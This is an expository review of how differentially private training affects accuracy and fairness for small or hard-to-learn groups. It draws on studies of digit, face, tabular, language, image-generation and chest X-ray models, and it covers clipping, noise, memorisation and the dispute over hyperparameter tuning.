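This account goes back to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut the images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. They trained for 60 epochs with the batch size, clipping limit and noise used above, which gave ε = 6.23. A batch holds two or three 8s on average, and about one batch in ten holds none. To separate the effects of clipping and noise in DP-SGD, they also trained with only clipping and with only noise, neither of which gives a DP guarantee.

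| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 | Length of the 8s' average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then a quick fall |
| Both | 77% | Up to 170, still 110 after 60 epochs |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which the network rarely confuses with an 8, fell only from 99% to 98% with both.

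Clipping and noise each lowered accuracy on the 8s by four points when used alone, but by twenty when used together. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that, without clipping, the 8s' gradients are long enough to outweigh the noise, and that, without noise, even short steps can adjust the parts of the network that other digits do not use. With both, clipping cuts a gradient of length 110 to less than 1% of its size, leaving little to outweigh the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

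However, the experiment does not separate the effect of group size from that of difficulty. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose to shrink the class of 8s because the network already misclassified it most often, mistaking 8s for 9s or 3s. In their test on photographs of plants and animals, the DP model did well on reptiles, even though they were a fairly small class. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) treats "confusable" groups, whose features closely resemble another group's, as a second kind of group at risk from clipping.

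The size of the loss also depends on the network and the training settings. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with a different small network and ε = 5.90, where 8s made up about 1% of the data. Accuracy fell from 84% to 26% on 8s and from 98% to 89% on 2s. The next section covers a dispute, described by Demelius and colleagues, over how much of such losses comes from poorly tuned settings.

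### Long inputs and uncertain predictions

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, derived an equation for the loss that DP adds for each group. For one step of DP-SGD with learning rate η, and leaving out a small correction to the clipping term, the extra loss for group a is about

$$\underbrace{\eta\,\langle g_a,\;g-\bar g\rangle}_{\text{clipping}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)}_{\text{noise}}$$

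Here g_a is the group's average gradient, g and ḡ are the average gradients of all the data before and after clipping, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. The angle brackets measure overlap, so clipping harms a group most when it removes the part of the gradient that would have reduced that group's loss. Tr(H_a), the trace of the Hessian, measures how sharply the group's loss curves around the current parameters, and random changes to the parameters raise a sharply curved loss more than a flat one.

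Both terms depend on the data. In a simple linear classifier, the length of an example's gradient is proportional to the length of its input vector x, and the trace is proportional to

$$\lVert x\rVert^2\Big(1-\sum_k f_k^2\Big)$$

where f_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. Doubling the length of the input quadruples the damage from noise. The second factor is 0.5 when the model is split evenly between two classes and 0.02 when it is 99% sure, so the noise does about 25 times as much damage to an example on the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other. With a low clipping limit the clipping term dominates, and with a high one the noise term does.

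Group size played only a minor part in their experiments. They also proved a condition under which clipping must harm one group more than another. For equally large groups, the condition holds if the first group's average gradient is at least as long as 4.3 times the second's plus 6.7 times the clipping limit. If the first group is 1% of the data, both multiples rise to about 250, so the condition is much easier to meet for large, hard groups than for small ones. Clipping may still harm a group more when the condition isn't met. When Esipova and colleagues tested the condition on census data about income, clipping harmed one sex more, but the condition wasn't met at any step of training.

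The equation requires a loss that is smooth enough to differentiate twice, and the comparison between groups also requires a convex, bowl-shaped loss and a small learning rate. The loss of a neural network is not convex, but Tran and colleagues report the same patterns in experiments that broke these assumptions.

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, also found that the distance to the decision boundary matters. They proved that the change in a subgroup gap is at most the distance between the private and non-private models, multiplied by a number that is small when predictions are confident. If every prediction is far enough from the boundary, DP need not change the gap at all. The bound is also inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

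### Gradients that point the wrong way

Esipova and colleagues argue that clipping does harm mainly by changing the direction of the step. Suppose nine examples from a large group each have a gradient of length 1 pointing east, and one example from a small group has a gradient of length 9 pointing north. Their sum points north-east. With a clipping limit of 1, the sum becomes nine units east and one north, only 6 degrees from due east. The step is shorter and has turned away from the small group's gradient. A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter step but not for the wrong direction. Clipping turns the step the same way each time, while noise has no preferred direction.

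Clipping shortens training steps and changes their direction. One experiment tested these two errors separately on the digits, without noise. One network took steps in the correct direction but at the length clipping would give them, and it reached 93.5% accuracy on the rare 8s and 99.0% on the 2s. Another took full-length steps in the direction clipping produces, and it reached 84.1% and 96.8%. Wrong directions reduced accuracy more than short steps did, mostly on the 8s.

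The change in gradient direction cannot be the whole explanation, though. Clipping alone changes the direction, yet it lowered accuracy by only four points in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, and the large drop appeared when they added noise as well. The theory also compares groups one step at a time, again assuming a convex loss and a small learning rate, and Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from single steps does not simply sum to the harm in the finished model.

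### Weak features

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, avoid the convexity assumption by analysing a specific small neural network on artificial data. Each input has two parts, a feature that identifies its class and random background. Each class has a common feature and a rare one. Their upper limit on the loss that DP adds for a group is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\sigma_n}{S}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_p\sqrt d}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

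where γ is the group's share of the data, σ_n the DP noise, S the clipping limit, σ_p the strength of the background, d the length of each part and ‖u‖ the strength of the group's feature. Group size and difficulty multiply each other. The first four rows below use the settings of their own synthetic experiment, and the last two are invented for comparison:

| Group | Share of data | Feature strength | Limit on added loss, relative to the first row |
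|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common feature | 44% | 4 | 1 |
| Class 1, rare feature | 22% | 2 | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common feature | 22% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare feature | 11% | 0.5 | 13 |
| Large but hard | 44% | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Small but easy | 11% | 4 | 4 |

These ratios compare upper bounds on the losses, so the ratios between measured losses may be different. In the experiment, groups with stronger features did have lower losses, and the differences between groups grew with the noise.

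The theory assumes that the features of different groups have nothing in common, that each batch contains a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, and that features are much stronger than the background and the DP noise. The evidence on real images is weaker. Xu and Chen shrank the objects in images by adding blank borders, and accuracy on digits under DP at ε = 3 fell from 97% to 86%. Smaller digits are harder to read without DP too, so the drop does not show how much the noise contributed.

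### A large but hard group

The explanations differ most clearly for a group that has plenty of examples but is difficult to classify:

| Proposed cause | What the argument assumes | Prediction for a large but hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples per batch | No formal theory, only experiments that vary class size | Little extra loss |
| Hard or easily confused examples | Hard examples keep long gradients throughout training | Extra loss |
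| Long inputs, closeness to the decision boundary | Smooth loss, and a convex one for comparing groups | Extra loss, whatever the group's size |
| Change of gradient direction | Smooth loss, and a convex one for comparing groups | Extra loss if clipping turns the step away from the group |
| Weak features relative to noise | Two-layer network, features with nothing in common | Extra loss, which the group's size partly offsets |

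The evidence favours explanations that include how hard a group is to learn, as well as its size. Esipova and colleagues trained on two census datasets with equal numbers of men and women, and DP-SGD still widened the gap between the sexes. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) divided photographs of celebrities into subpopulations using two different sets of 11 attributes. The subpopulations had similar sizes under both divisions, but under only one did the small ones lose much more accuracy from private training than the large ones.

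Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SoK: What Makes Private Learning Unfair?*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that unequal group sizes are not necessary for the disparate impact of DP. They think the likely conditions are a dataset that is small overall and groups at different distances from the decision boundary. They infer much of this from a few studies, and group size can still matter even if it isn't necessary. Size and difficulty are also hard to separate in practice, because having few examples is one reason a group is hard to learn.

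### Limits on any private algorithm

A better algorithm could in principle avoid the losses caused by DP-SGD's clipping, but other results apply to every DP algorithm. They concern long-tailed data, which has a few common subpopulations and many rare ones.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers subpopulations that appear exactly once in a training set of n examples. Some make up about one in n of all cases, so a model that learns the example's label will get similar cases right in future. Others are so rare that learning the label barely improves accuracy. A learner cannot tell from a single example which kind it has, so it has to fit them all, including the outliers, to benefit from the useful ones.

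He defines memorisation of a label as the probability that the model gets an example right when trained with it, minus the same probability when trained without it. This is narrower than the memorisation of text in extraction attacks, because the model need only retain the label. In its simplest form, his theorem is

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times\text{(one-off examples that the model gets wrong)}$$

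where τ₁ is the average share of the population that a subpopulation makes up, given that it appeared once. The proof relies on labels being independent of frequencies. Getting a one-off example wrong therefore costs, on average, that subpopulation's expected share of future cases, and the costs add up. In Feldman's example, with 50,000 examples and as many possible subpopulations, 17% of the examples are one-offs and τ₁ is 0.47/n. Guessing their labels among ten classes would add about 7 percentage points of error (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9), when the best possible error is about 15%.

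DP directly limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose a model trained without an example has a 10% chance of predicting its label correctly. If δ is negligible, DP guarantees that adding the example to the training set raises this chance to at most 27% at ε = 1. The limit rises to more than 95% at ε = 3 and to 99.97% at ε = 8. Feldman's argument is therefore strong when ε is about 1 or less, but at the larger values common in practice, the DP guarantee alone hardly restricts label memorisation.

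Experiments give the theory some support. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from standard image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. But the theorem is exact only in a simplified setting where each subpopulation is a single point. It extends to images only if learning one example changes the model's answers for the rest of that example's subpopulation. Feldman proves this for some simple classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

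Sanyal and colleagues apply a similar model to the gap between groups. Their data contain a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, and the rare ones together form the minority group. They consider any DP algorithm with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that makes no mistakes on subpopulations it has seen more than once. For some data distributions, such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5%, but its error on the minority group is at least 50 points higher.

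The proof is based on the number of rare subpopulations that appear in the training data once or not at all. If each appears once on average, about 37% will be missing by chance and another 37% will have a single example. A strict DP algorithm can do little better than guess on both groups. An ordinary model could memorise the single examples but would also guess on the missing subpopulations. The theorem therefore describes the whole gap, only part of which comes from DP.

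A simple algorithm from the same paper shows why rare subpopulations suffer under DP. It flips each training label at random with a probability of 1/(1 + e^ε), then gives each subpopulation the majority label among its own examples. With two possible labels, the chance of a wrong answer works out as follows:

| Examples of the subpopulation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 4.7% |
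| 5 | 45% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 101 | 31% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 6,001 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Every record gets the same protection, but only large subpopulations have enough records for the random flips to average out. The disadvantage depends on ε, since a hundred records are too few at ε = 0.1 but five are enough at ε = 3.

Sanyal and colleagues prove more generally that any DP algorithm must often misclassify subpopulations with fewer than about 0.69/ε examples, or about seven at ε = 0.1. The cutoff comes from group privacy. Changing the labels of that many examples can at most double the probability of any outcome, apart from δ, so the model cannot reliably learn those labels. Above ε = 0.69 the cutoff is less than one example, so the result applies to no subpopulation.

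Very strict privacy can also make the gap small, but only because the model fails on common subpopulations too. This happened at very low ε in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but among models with at least 75% overall accuracy, a lower ε meant a wider gap.

These theorems don't explain the experiment with 500 images of the digit 8 and ε = 6.23. Accuracy fell from 97% to 77% because of the way DP-SGD learns, so a different private method might avoid some of the loss.

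### Pretrained models

The theorems also have limited relevance to models pretrained on public data before private training. Feldman's argument and that of Sanyal and colleagues both depend on labels that a learner cannot infer from other data. When two labels are equally likely, the general result of Sanyal and colleagues implies an error of at least 16.7% on a very rare subpopulation. If pretraining lets the model predict the label with 95% certainty, that minimum drops to 1.7%. Public examples of a rare group can thus replace private ones that DP would prevent the model from memorising.

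Pretraining on public data helps only if the public data resemble the private data. Xu and Chen pretrained networks on ordinary images, then used rotated images to fine-tune them with DP and to test them. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 91% with no rotation to 43% at 45 degrees, below a simpler network's 51%. In their theory, pretraining on sufficiently different data can produce a worse model than training from scratch. Public collections often have gaps too. Xu and Chen point out that more than 45% of the images in ImageNet come from the United States, and only 3% from China and India together.

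## How consistently do smaller groups lose more accuracy?

The claim that private training reduces accuracy most for small groups goes back to three experiments from 2019, on faces, tweets and wildlife photographs. Later studies have often, but not always, found the same result, and researchers disagree about how much of the extra accuracy loss comes from differential privacy and how much from poorly chosen training settings.

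### The experiments of 2019

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained each classifier with DP (δ = 10⁻⁶) and without it. To classify gender in photographs, they fine-tuned a pretrained image network with 11 million parameters for 60 epochs on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, aiming for ε below 10. DP reduced accuracy more on the darker faces than on the lighter ones. However, the two sets of faces came from different photo collections, so picture style as well as skin colour may have affected the result. They also trained a model to predict age from 60,000 faces and compared its accuracy across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The DP model tended to be less accurate on the smaller combinations, and accuracy fell most in the classes where the non-private model was already least accurate.

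The second classifier sorted tweets into positive and negative. The training set held 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, each half positive and half negative. After two days of training, a private model with ε below 10 still performed worse than the ordinary one, so the researchers made the task easier by adding a special emoji to 90% of the tweets that indicated both sentiment and dialect. They trained two private models on this version, with ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. Every model learned the standard English tweets almost perfectly, but the private ones lost far more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. The models mostly had to learn what a few emoji meant, and only about 900 tweets had the emoji for the smaller group. The experiment therefore shows that DP slows the learning of a rare signal, but it is weak evidence about how well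 a private model would understand the dialect itself.

The third used 60,000 photographs of plants and animals in eight broad classes, ranging from 20,574 birds to 1,119 ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67, the private model almost matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones, except reptiles. A full private run took about four days, so the researchers completed only one, with a single choice of settings. Limited memory restricted batches to 32 images, so the average batch contained less than one image of a fish.

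Later experiments mostly found harm in the same direction, but the role of group size was less certain. Yao and Juarez report that *Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) found that even a slight imbalance between groups could produce a gap in accuracy. In smile detection, however, the gap grew significantly only once the larger group outnumbered the smaller by 999 to 1. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) tested four tasks and found that DP widened the gaps between groups under ordinary training but narrowed them under a training objective designed to protect the worst-off group.

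### The dispute over tuning

Developers tune a model by trying many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and clipping limit, and keeping the best. Many early studies tuned an ordinary model and then switched on DP without changing anything else. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argued in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that this puts the private model at a disadvantage and causes much of the reported unfairness.

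They used five tabular datasets: two on income, one on employment, one on passing the US bar exam, and one on re-arrest. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary model with its best settings, a private model that reused those settings, and a private model with settings chosen for private training. They formed groups by combining race and sex, and measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

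| Dataset | AUROC: no DP | AUROC: DP, reused settings | AUROC: DP, tuned | AUROC gap: no DP | AUROC gap: DP, reused settings | AUROC gap: DP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (1994 census) | 0.906 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.184 |
| Income (California, 2018) | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.882 | 0.255 | 0.350 | 0.223 |
| Employment | 0.884 | 0.811 | 0.870 | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.207 |
| Bar exam | 0.834 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
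| Re-arrest | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.686 | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

Tuning recovered most of the lost AUROC. The tuned private model had a smaller gap than the ordinary one on three of the five datasets, and a larger gap on the 1994 income data and the bar exam. The final training run used ε = 5, but the tuning search had already used the same records many times, which Santana de Oliveira and colleagues estimate added ε = 22. The total of 27 is a cautious upper estimate, but a formal guarantee that weak means little. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the untuned private models the full ε = 27, and these still did worse.

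Demelius and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that reusing the ordinary settings had significantly widened the AUROC gap on only two of the five datasets, the two on income. Tuning removed the extra gap in the California data but did not reduce it in the 1994 data. So even the study that raised the objection only partly supports the idea that tuning solves the problem.

Their own experiments covered six datasets, two of them image collections. Both tuned and untuned private models used ε = 5. For each dataset, they compared two groups and tried up to 384 combinations of settings. Each table cell gives the value without DP, then with DP and reused settings, then with DP and tuned settings. Accuracy is in percent, and accuracy gaps are in percentage points.

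| Task | Smaller group and its share of the data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (1994 census) | Women, 32% | 85.6 / 84.9 / 85.3 | 11.3 / 12.0 / 11.8 | 0.048 / 0.047 / 0.047 |
| Bar exam | Women, 44% | 85.8 / 82.4 / 83.0 | 2.0 / 2.2 / unclear | 0.035 / 0.039 / 0.038 |
| Re-arrest | Women, 18% | 65.3 / 54.6 / 64.8 | 4.9 / 11.5 / 2.7 | 0.008 / 0.024 / 0.007 |
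| Employment | People with vision difficulty, 2% | 83.3 / 83.2 / 83.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.035 / 0.045 / 0.043 |
| Telling men from women in photographs | People wearing glasses, 7% | 96.1 / 93.8 / 94.4 | 5.4 / 9.1 / 9.3 | 0.033 / 0.087 / 0.073 |
| Handwritten digits | The digit 8, 0.9% (compared with the digit 2) | 97.8 / 89.8 / 91.9 | 8.8 / 33.4 / 36.3 | 0.001 / 0.012 / 0.013 |

The unclear entry is 9.2 in the published results. This is probably a misprint, because the same paper lists the bar exam among the tasks where tuning narrowed the accuracy gap.

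Tuning improved the private model's overall performance on all six tasks, but its effect on the gaps was inconsistent. The next table lists the tasks where the changes were statistically significant. It also includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and the equalised odds difference. AUPRC depends on how many of the flagged cases are correct. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the gap in the share of true cases missed and the gap in the share of other people wrongly flagged.

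| Gap measured by | Wider under DP with reused settings | Narrower after tuning | Tuning removed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Income, re-arrest, photographs, digits | Income, bar exam, re-arrest | Re-arrest |
| AUROC | Re-arrest, employment, photographs, digits | Re-arrest, photographs | Re-arrest |
| AUPRC | Bar exam, re-arrest, employment, photographs, digits | Bar exam, re-arrest, photographs, digits | Bar exam, re-arrest |
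| Equalised odds | Income, employment, photographs | Income | Income |

Demelius and colleagues tested about 65 gaps for harm from differential privacy without correcting for the number of tests, so two or three of the findings of harm could be due to chance. The overall pattern is too strong for chance to explain, especially for the photographs and the digits, where the accuracy gap grew a great deal and tuning did not reduce it.

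They still recommend tuning on the private model. Settings reused from non-private training gave erratic results, and two configurations with the same accuracy without DP could have very different gaps between groups when trained with it. Among configurations tuned for DP, the more accurate ones generally had smaller gaps, and searching for fairness as well as accuracy would have gained little. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues were therefore right that bad settings exaggerate the harm, but tuning doesn't reliably remove it.

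### Which group lost

A wider accuracy gap does not always mean that the smaller group lost more. In the income data, women are the smaller group, and only 12% of them are high earners, compared with 31% of men. A model could therefore be right about 88% of women by calling them all low earners. The overall accuracy and group sizes imply that the ordinary model was right for about 93.2% of women and 82.0% of men. Under DP with reused settings, the figures are about 93.0% and 81.1%. The gap grew because men, the larger group, lost 0.9 points while women lost 0.2.

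Something similar happened with re-arrest. Half of the men in the data were re-arrested, but well under half of the women were. With reused settings, private training made the model nearly useless, and some versions predicted that nobody would be re-arrested. That prediction is correct for about 50% of the men and at least 61% of the women. The gap of about 11 points is close to the 11.5 that Demelius and colleagues measured. Tuning closed the gap by producing a model that worked.

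The results for the photographs clearly match the harm that the 2019 experiments described. By the same arithmetic, DP lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 85.4% for people wearing glasses, but only from 96.5% to 94.5% for everyone else. The rare class also lost far more accuracy in the digits task. The smaller group lost more accuracy than the larger one in two of the four tasks where DP widened the accuracy gap.

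### Why accuracy and AUROC can disagree

In the income data, DP widened the accuracy gap and left the AUROC gap alone. This can happen because only accuracy depends on the threshold. Suppose a model predicts high earnings whenever its score is above 0.5. Groups A and B each contain five high earners and five low earners, and without DP both groups get the same scores. With DP, A's scores stay as they were and B's fall:

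| | Scores of high earners | Scores of low earners | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with or without DP | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 | 90% | 0.96 |
| Group B, without DP | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 | 90% | 0.96 |
| Group B, with DP | 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.18, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 70% | 0.96 |

AUROC compares each high earner with each low earner, which makes 25 pairs in each group. The model ranks 24 of them correctly in all three rows, because only the lowest-scoring high earner falls below a low earner. In the last row, two more of group B's high earners score below 0.5, so the model misses three of the five. The accuracy gap grows from 0 to 20 points, while the AUROC gap stays at 0. A separate threshold of 0.35 for group B would bring its accuracy back to 90%. A new threshold could not have fixed a wider AUROC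 gap, because it doesn't change the ranking.

### When a gap shrinks because the model fails

Very strict privacy can shrink the gap between groups by making the model useless for everyone, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, because every group's AUROC then moves towards 0.5. Demelius and colleagues report that Farrand and colleagues saw gaps shrink at tight privacy budgets for this reason. The gap also shrank as the model got worse on the income data, although the cause there was a badly chosen clipping limit, not a smaller ε. With the worst limit, overall AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.814, and the AUROC gap fell from 0.048 to 0.021. The equalised odds difference fell to exactly zero, the fairest possible value on that measure, because the model no longer predicted a high income for anyone.

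If a model gives everyone the same answer, its accuracy in each group is the share of people for whom that answer is true. When predicting income, such a model is 88% accurate for women and 69% accurate for men, a gap of 19 points, compared with 11 for the ordinary model. It therefore seems less fair than the ordinary model by this measure, though it can seem fairer by others.

### Private image generation

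The same question arises for generative models, because a developer may want to share artificial images instead of real ones. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, tested a latent diffusion model, a common type of image generator. They pretrained it on 100,000 computer-rendered faces and then fine-tuned it with DP on real faces from either CelebA or FairFace. CelebA has about 203,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a necktie. FairFace has about 109,000 photographs labelled by race, gender and age group. To measure how much accuracy was lost, they trained a classifier on the generated faces and tested it on real ones.

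| Collection | Classifier's AUROC: no DP | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.891 | 0.789 | 0.548 |
| FairFace | 0.872 | 0.595 | 0.514 |

In FairFace at ε = 10, rarer demographic categories tended to lose a larger percentage of their AUROC, with a correlation of −0.73 between a category's frequency and its loss. In CelebA at the same ε, the correlation between an attribute's frequency and its loss was −0.08, which is practically zero. Classifiers lost a lot on smiling, neckties and glasses even though these are fairly common. Even in FairFace, two large categories, people in their twenties and people labelled Latino or Hispanic, each lost more than 20% of their AUROC.

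Archbold and colleagues suggest that an attribute loses more accuracy if it appears in only a small part of the face, since noise can then wipe out the few pixels that matter, but they did not test this. At ε = 1 the link with group size vanished in FairFace too, but there the likely reason is how the loss is measured. Once every category has an AUROC of about 0.5, its loss depends only on its starting AUROC. The experiment's error bars come from retraining the classifier five times, so they don't include how much the results would change if the private generator were trained again.

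### Dialects and languages

Speakers of less common dialects and languages are an obvious group to worry about, but there is little evidence about them. Of the studies here, only the 2019 tweet experiment compared accuracy on two dialects with and without DP, and it relied on the added emoji.

The closest study on languages is Rust and Søgaard (2023), *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*. They took XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and fine-tuned it with ε between 1 and 30 to label parts of speech and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained in seven languages and tested in seven others. Accuracy fell as privacy became stronger, and at ε = 1 they found no settings that made the model substantially better than guessing on the second task. But every training language had the same number of sentences, so none was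 underrepresented in the private data. Their accuracy figures are also averages over the test languages, so they don't show whether Swahili lost more than German.

The same paper gives a proof that privacy and equal performance across languages are compatible. The proof assumes that the model represents a sentence and its translations identically, and that every sentence in the training data appears in every language. The model then performs equally well in all languages, and removing a sentence in one language does not affect it as long as the translations remain. Rust and Søgaard acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold in practice, and that such a model could still reveal a person's social security number, hiding only the language in which it appeared. The proof does not cover languages with little text and few translations of it.

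Google's Gboard keyboard has private next-word models in several languages, but the reported results are limited evidence about smaller groups. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that the private models matched or slightly outperformed non-private ones for English in the United States and Portuguese in Brazil, but both languages have very large numbers of users. In Europe, the private neural models beat an older, simpler type of model, so that comparison does not isolate DP's effect on accuracy. Federated training can also serve languages unequally without DP. In *FedLLM-Bench* (2024), clients with data in eight languages did better on average by training together than alone, but not in every language.

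Other research on private language models examines bias against groups of people rather than accuracy for the people who use the model, with mixed results. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning with DP increased gender bias compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, found that DP can make a classifier worse at separating positive from negative examples about protected groups, and that the size of the effect depends on both the data and ε.

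VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with DP at ε = 2, seems less biased than ordinary Gemma models on some tests. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared it with two of those models on pairs of sentences, one of which contains a stereotype. On one set of 1,508 pairs, VaultGemma gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 58%, compared with 63% for Gemma 3 1B and 64% for Gemma 2 2B. A neutral model would score 50%. Results were mixed when the models wrote their own text, and on tests with tables and multiple-choice questions the models were too close to guessing for the comparison to mean much. VaultGemma is also a weaker model in general, so it may have learned fewer associations of every kind, including stereotypes.

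### What a study has to report

A gap in a private model means little without the gap in an ordinary model that the researchers tuned with equal care. It also helps to report each group's accuracy and not only the difference. For two groups A and B, the extra harm to B is

$$\left(\text{acc}_B^{\text{no DP}}-\text{acc}_B^{\text{DP}}\right)-\left(\text{acc}_A^{\text{no DP}}-\text{acc}_A^{\text{DP}}\right)$$

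For the income data, with women as group B, this is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 points. The result is negative because men lost more accuracy than women, which an unsigned gap would not show.

Researchers should also describe which settings they searched during tuning, which measure they tried to maximise, and whether the reported ε includes the search. The same model can have an ε of 5 or 27 depending on whether the search is counted, as in the study by Santana de Oliveira and colleagues.

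The number of test examples in each group matters as much as the number in training. The test set for the 2019 face experiment had 5,000 images in the same proportions as the training set, which makes about 83 darker faces. If the true accuracy in a group is 80%, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is roughly:

| People from the group in the test set | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±10 points |
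| 83 | ±9 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points |

The first row is a real case from the 1994 income data, where Santana de Oliveira and colleagues had only 60 American Indian and Inuit women to test on. Error rates among high earners depend on even fewer people, perhaps seven if these women earned high incomes as often as women overall. A rate based on so few people can take only a few values, which may be why the equalised odds difference for their tuned private model was exactly 0.8 in all ten runs. Comparing the best and worst of ten such groups adds to the problem, because the most extreme results tend to come from the smallest groups.

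Private training adds random noise, so a study also needs several training runs, each with fresh noise. More runs do not make up for a small test set, though. Testing ten runs on the same 60 women shows how much accuracy varies from run to run, but not how accurate the model would be on 60 other women.

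## What happens to patient subgroups in medical models?

Hospitals hold some of the most sensitive training data, and a model that misses disease more often in one group of patients can do serious harm. An early study of private medical models found them too inaccurate to use. Later teams trained private models that came much closer to the accuracy of non-private ones, and they mostly reported little added disparity between groups. But they tested few groups, and their results for missed diagnoses are less reassuring than those for AUROC.

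### Early results

That early study is now mainly of historical interest. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues trained models on two collections. One was MIMIC-III, an older version of the MIMIC-IV hospital database, with 21,877 intensive-care stays. The other had 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with 14 diseases. On a percentage scale, where 50 is chance, their AUROC results were:

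| Prediction | No DP | Almost no noise (ε above 100,000) | Strong privacy (ε from 0.8 to 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, logistic regression | 82 | 76 | 60 |
| Death in intensive care, neural network | 79 | 59 | 53 |
| Stay longer than three days, logistic regression | 69 | 66 | 60 |
| Need for drugs that raise blood pressure, logistic regression | 90 | 87 | 77 |
| Diseases on chest X-rays, neural network | 84 | 51 | 49 |

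The health-record comparison was between white and Black patients, and the X-ray comparison was between men and women. Differential privacy had little effect on the usual subgroup gaps, probably because the models had come to perform so poorly for everyone.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training patient raised or lowered the model's error on a given test patient. Without DP, Black training patients were the most helpful group for predicting deaths among Black test patients, but with DP, white training patients were. They considered this a harm that ordinary fairness measures miss.

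The finding is narrow. The method assumes a convex loss, so the researchers could apply it only to logistic regression, and they ran it on one health records task, not on the X-rays. The average influence of Black training patients on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, but the standard deviations were 2.19 and 1.45. By then the model's AUROC was 60. Knowing which patients most influence such a weak model does not establish that Black patients got worse predictions than white patients.

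The X-ray result is also weak evidence about the effect of privacy itself. AUROC had already dropped to 51 with so little noise that the privacy guarantee was meaningless, so the training set-up probably caused the drop.

### Better training

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, a study from Google DeepMind, got far better results on similar images. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million everyday photographs, then used DP-SGD to fine-tune it on two collections of chest X-rays:

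| Collection | Images | AUROC: no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 |

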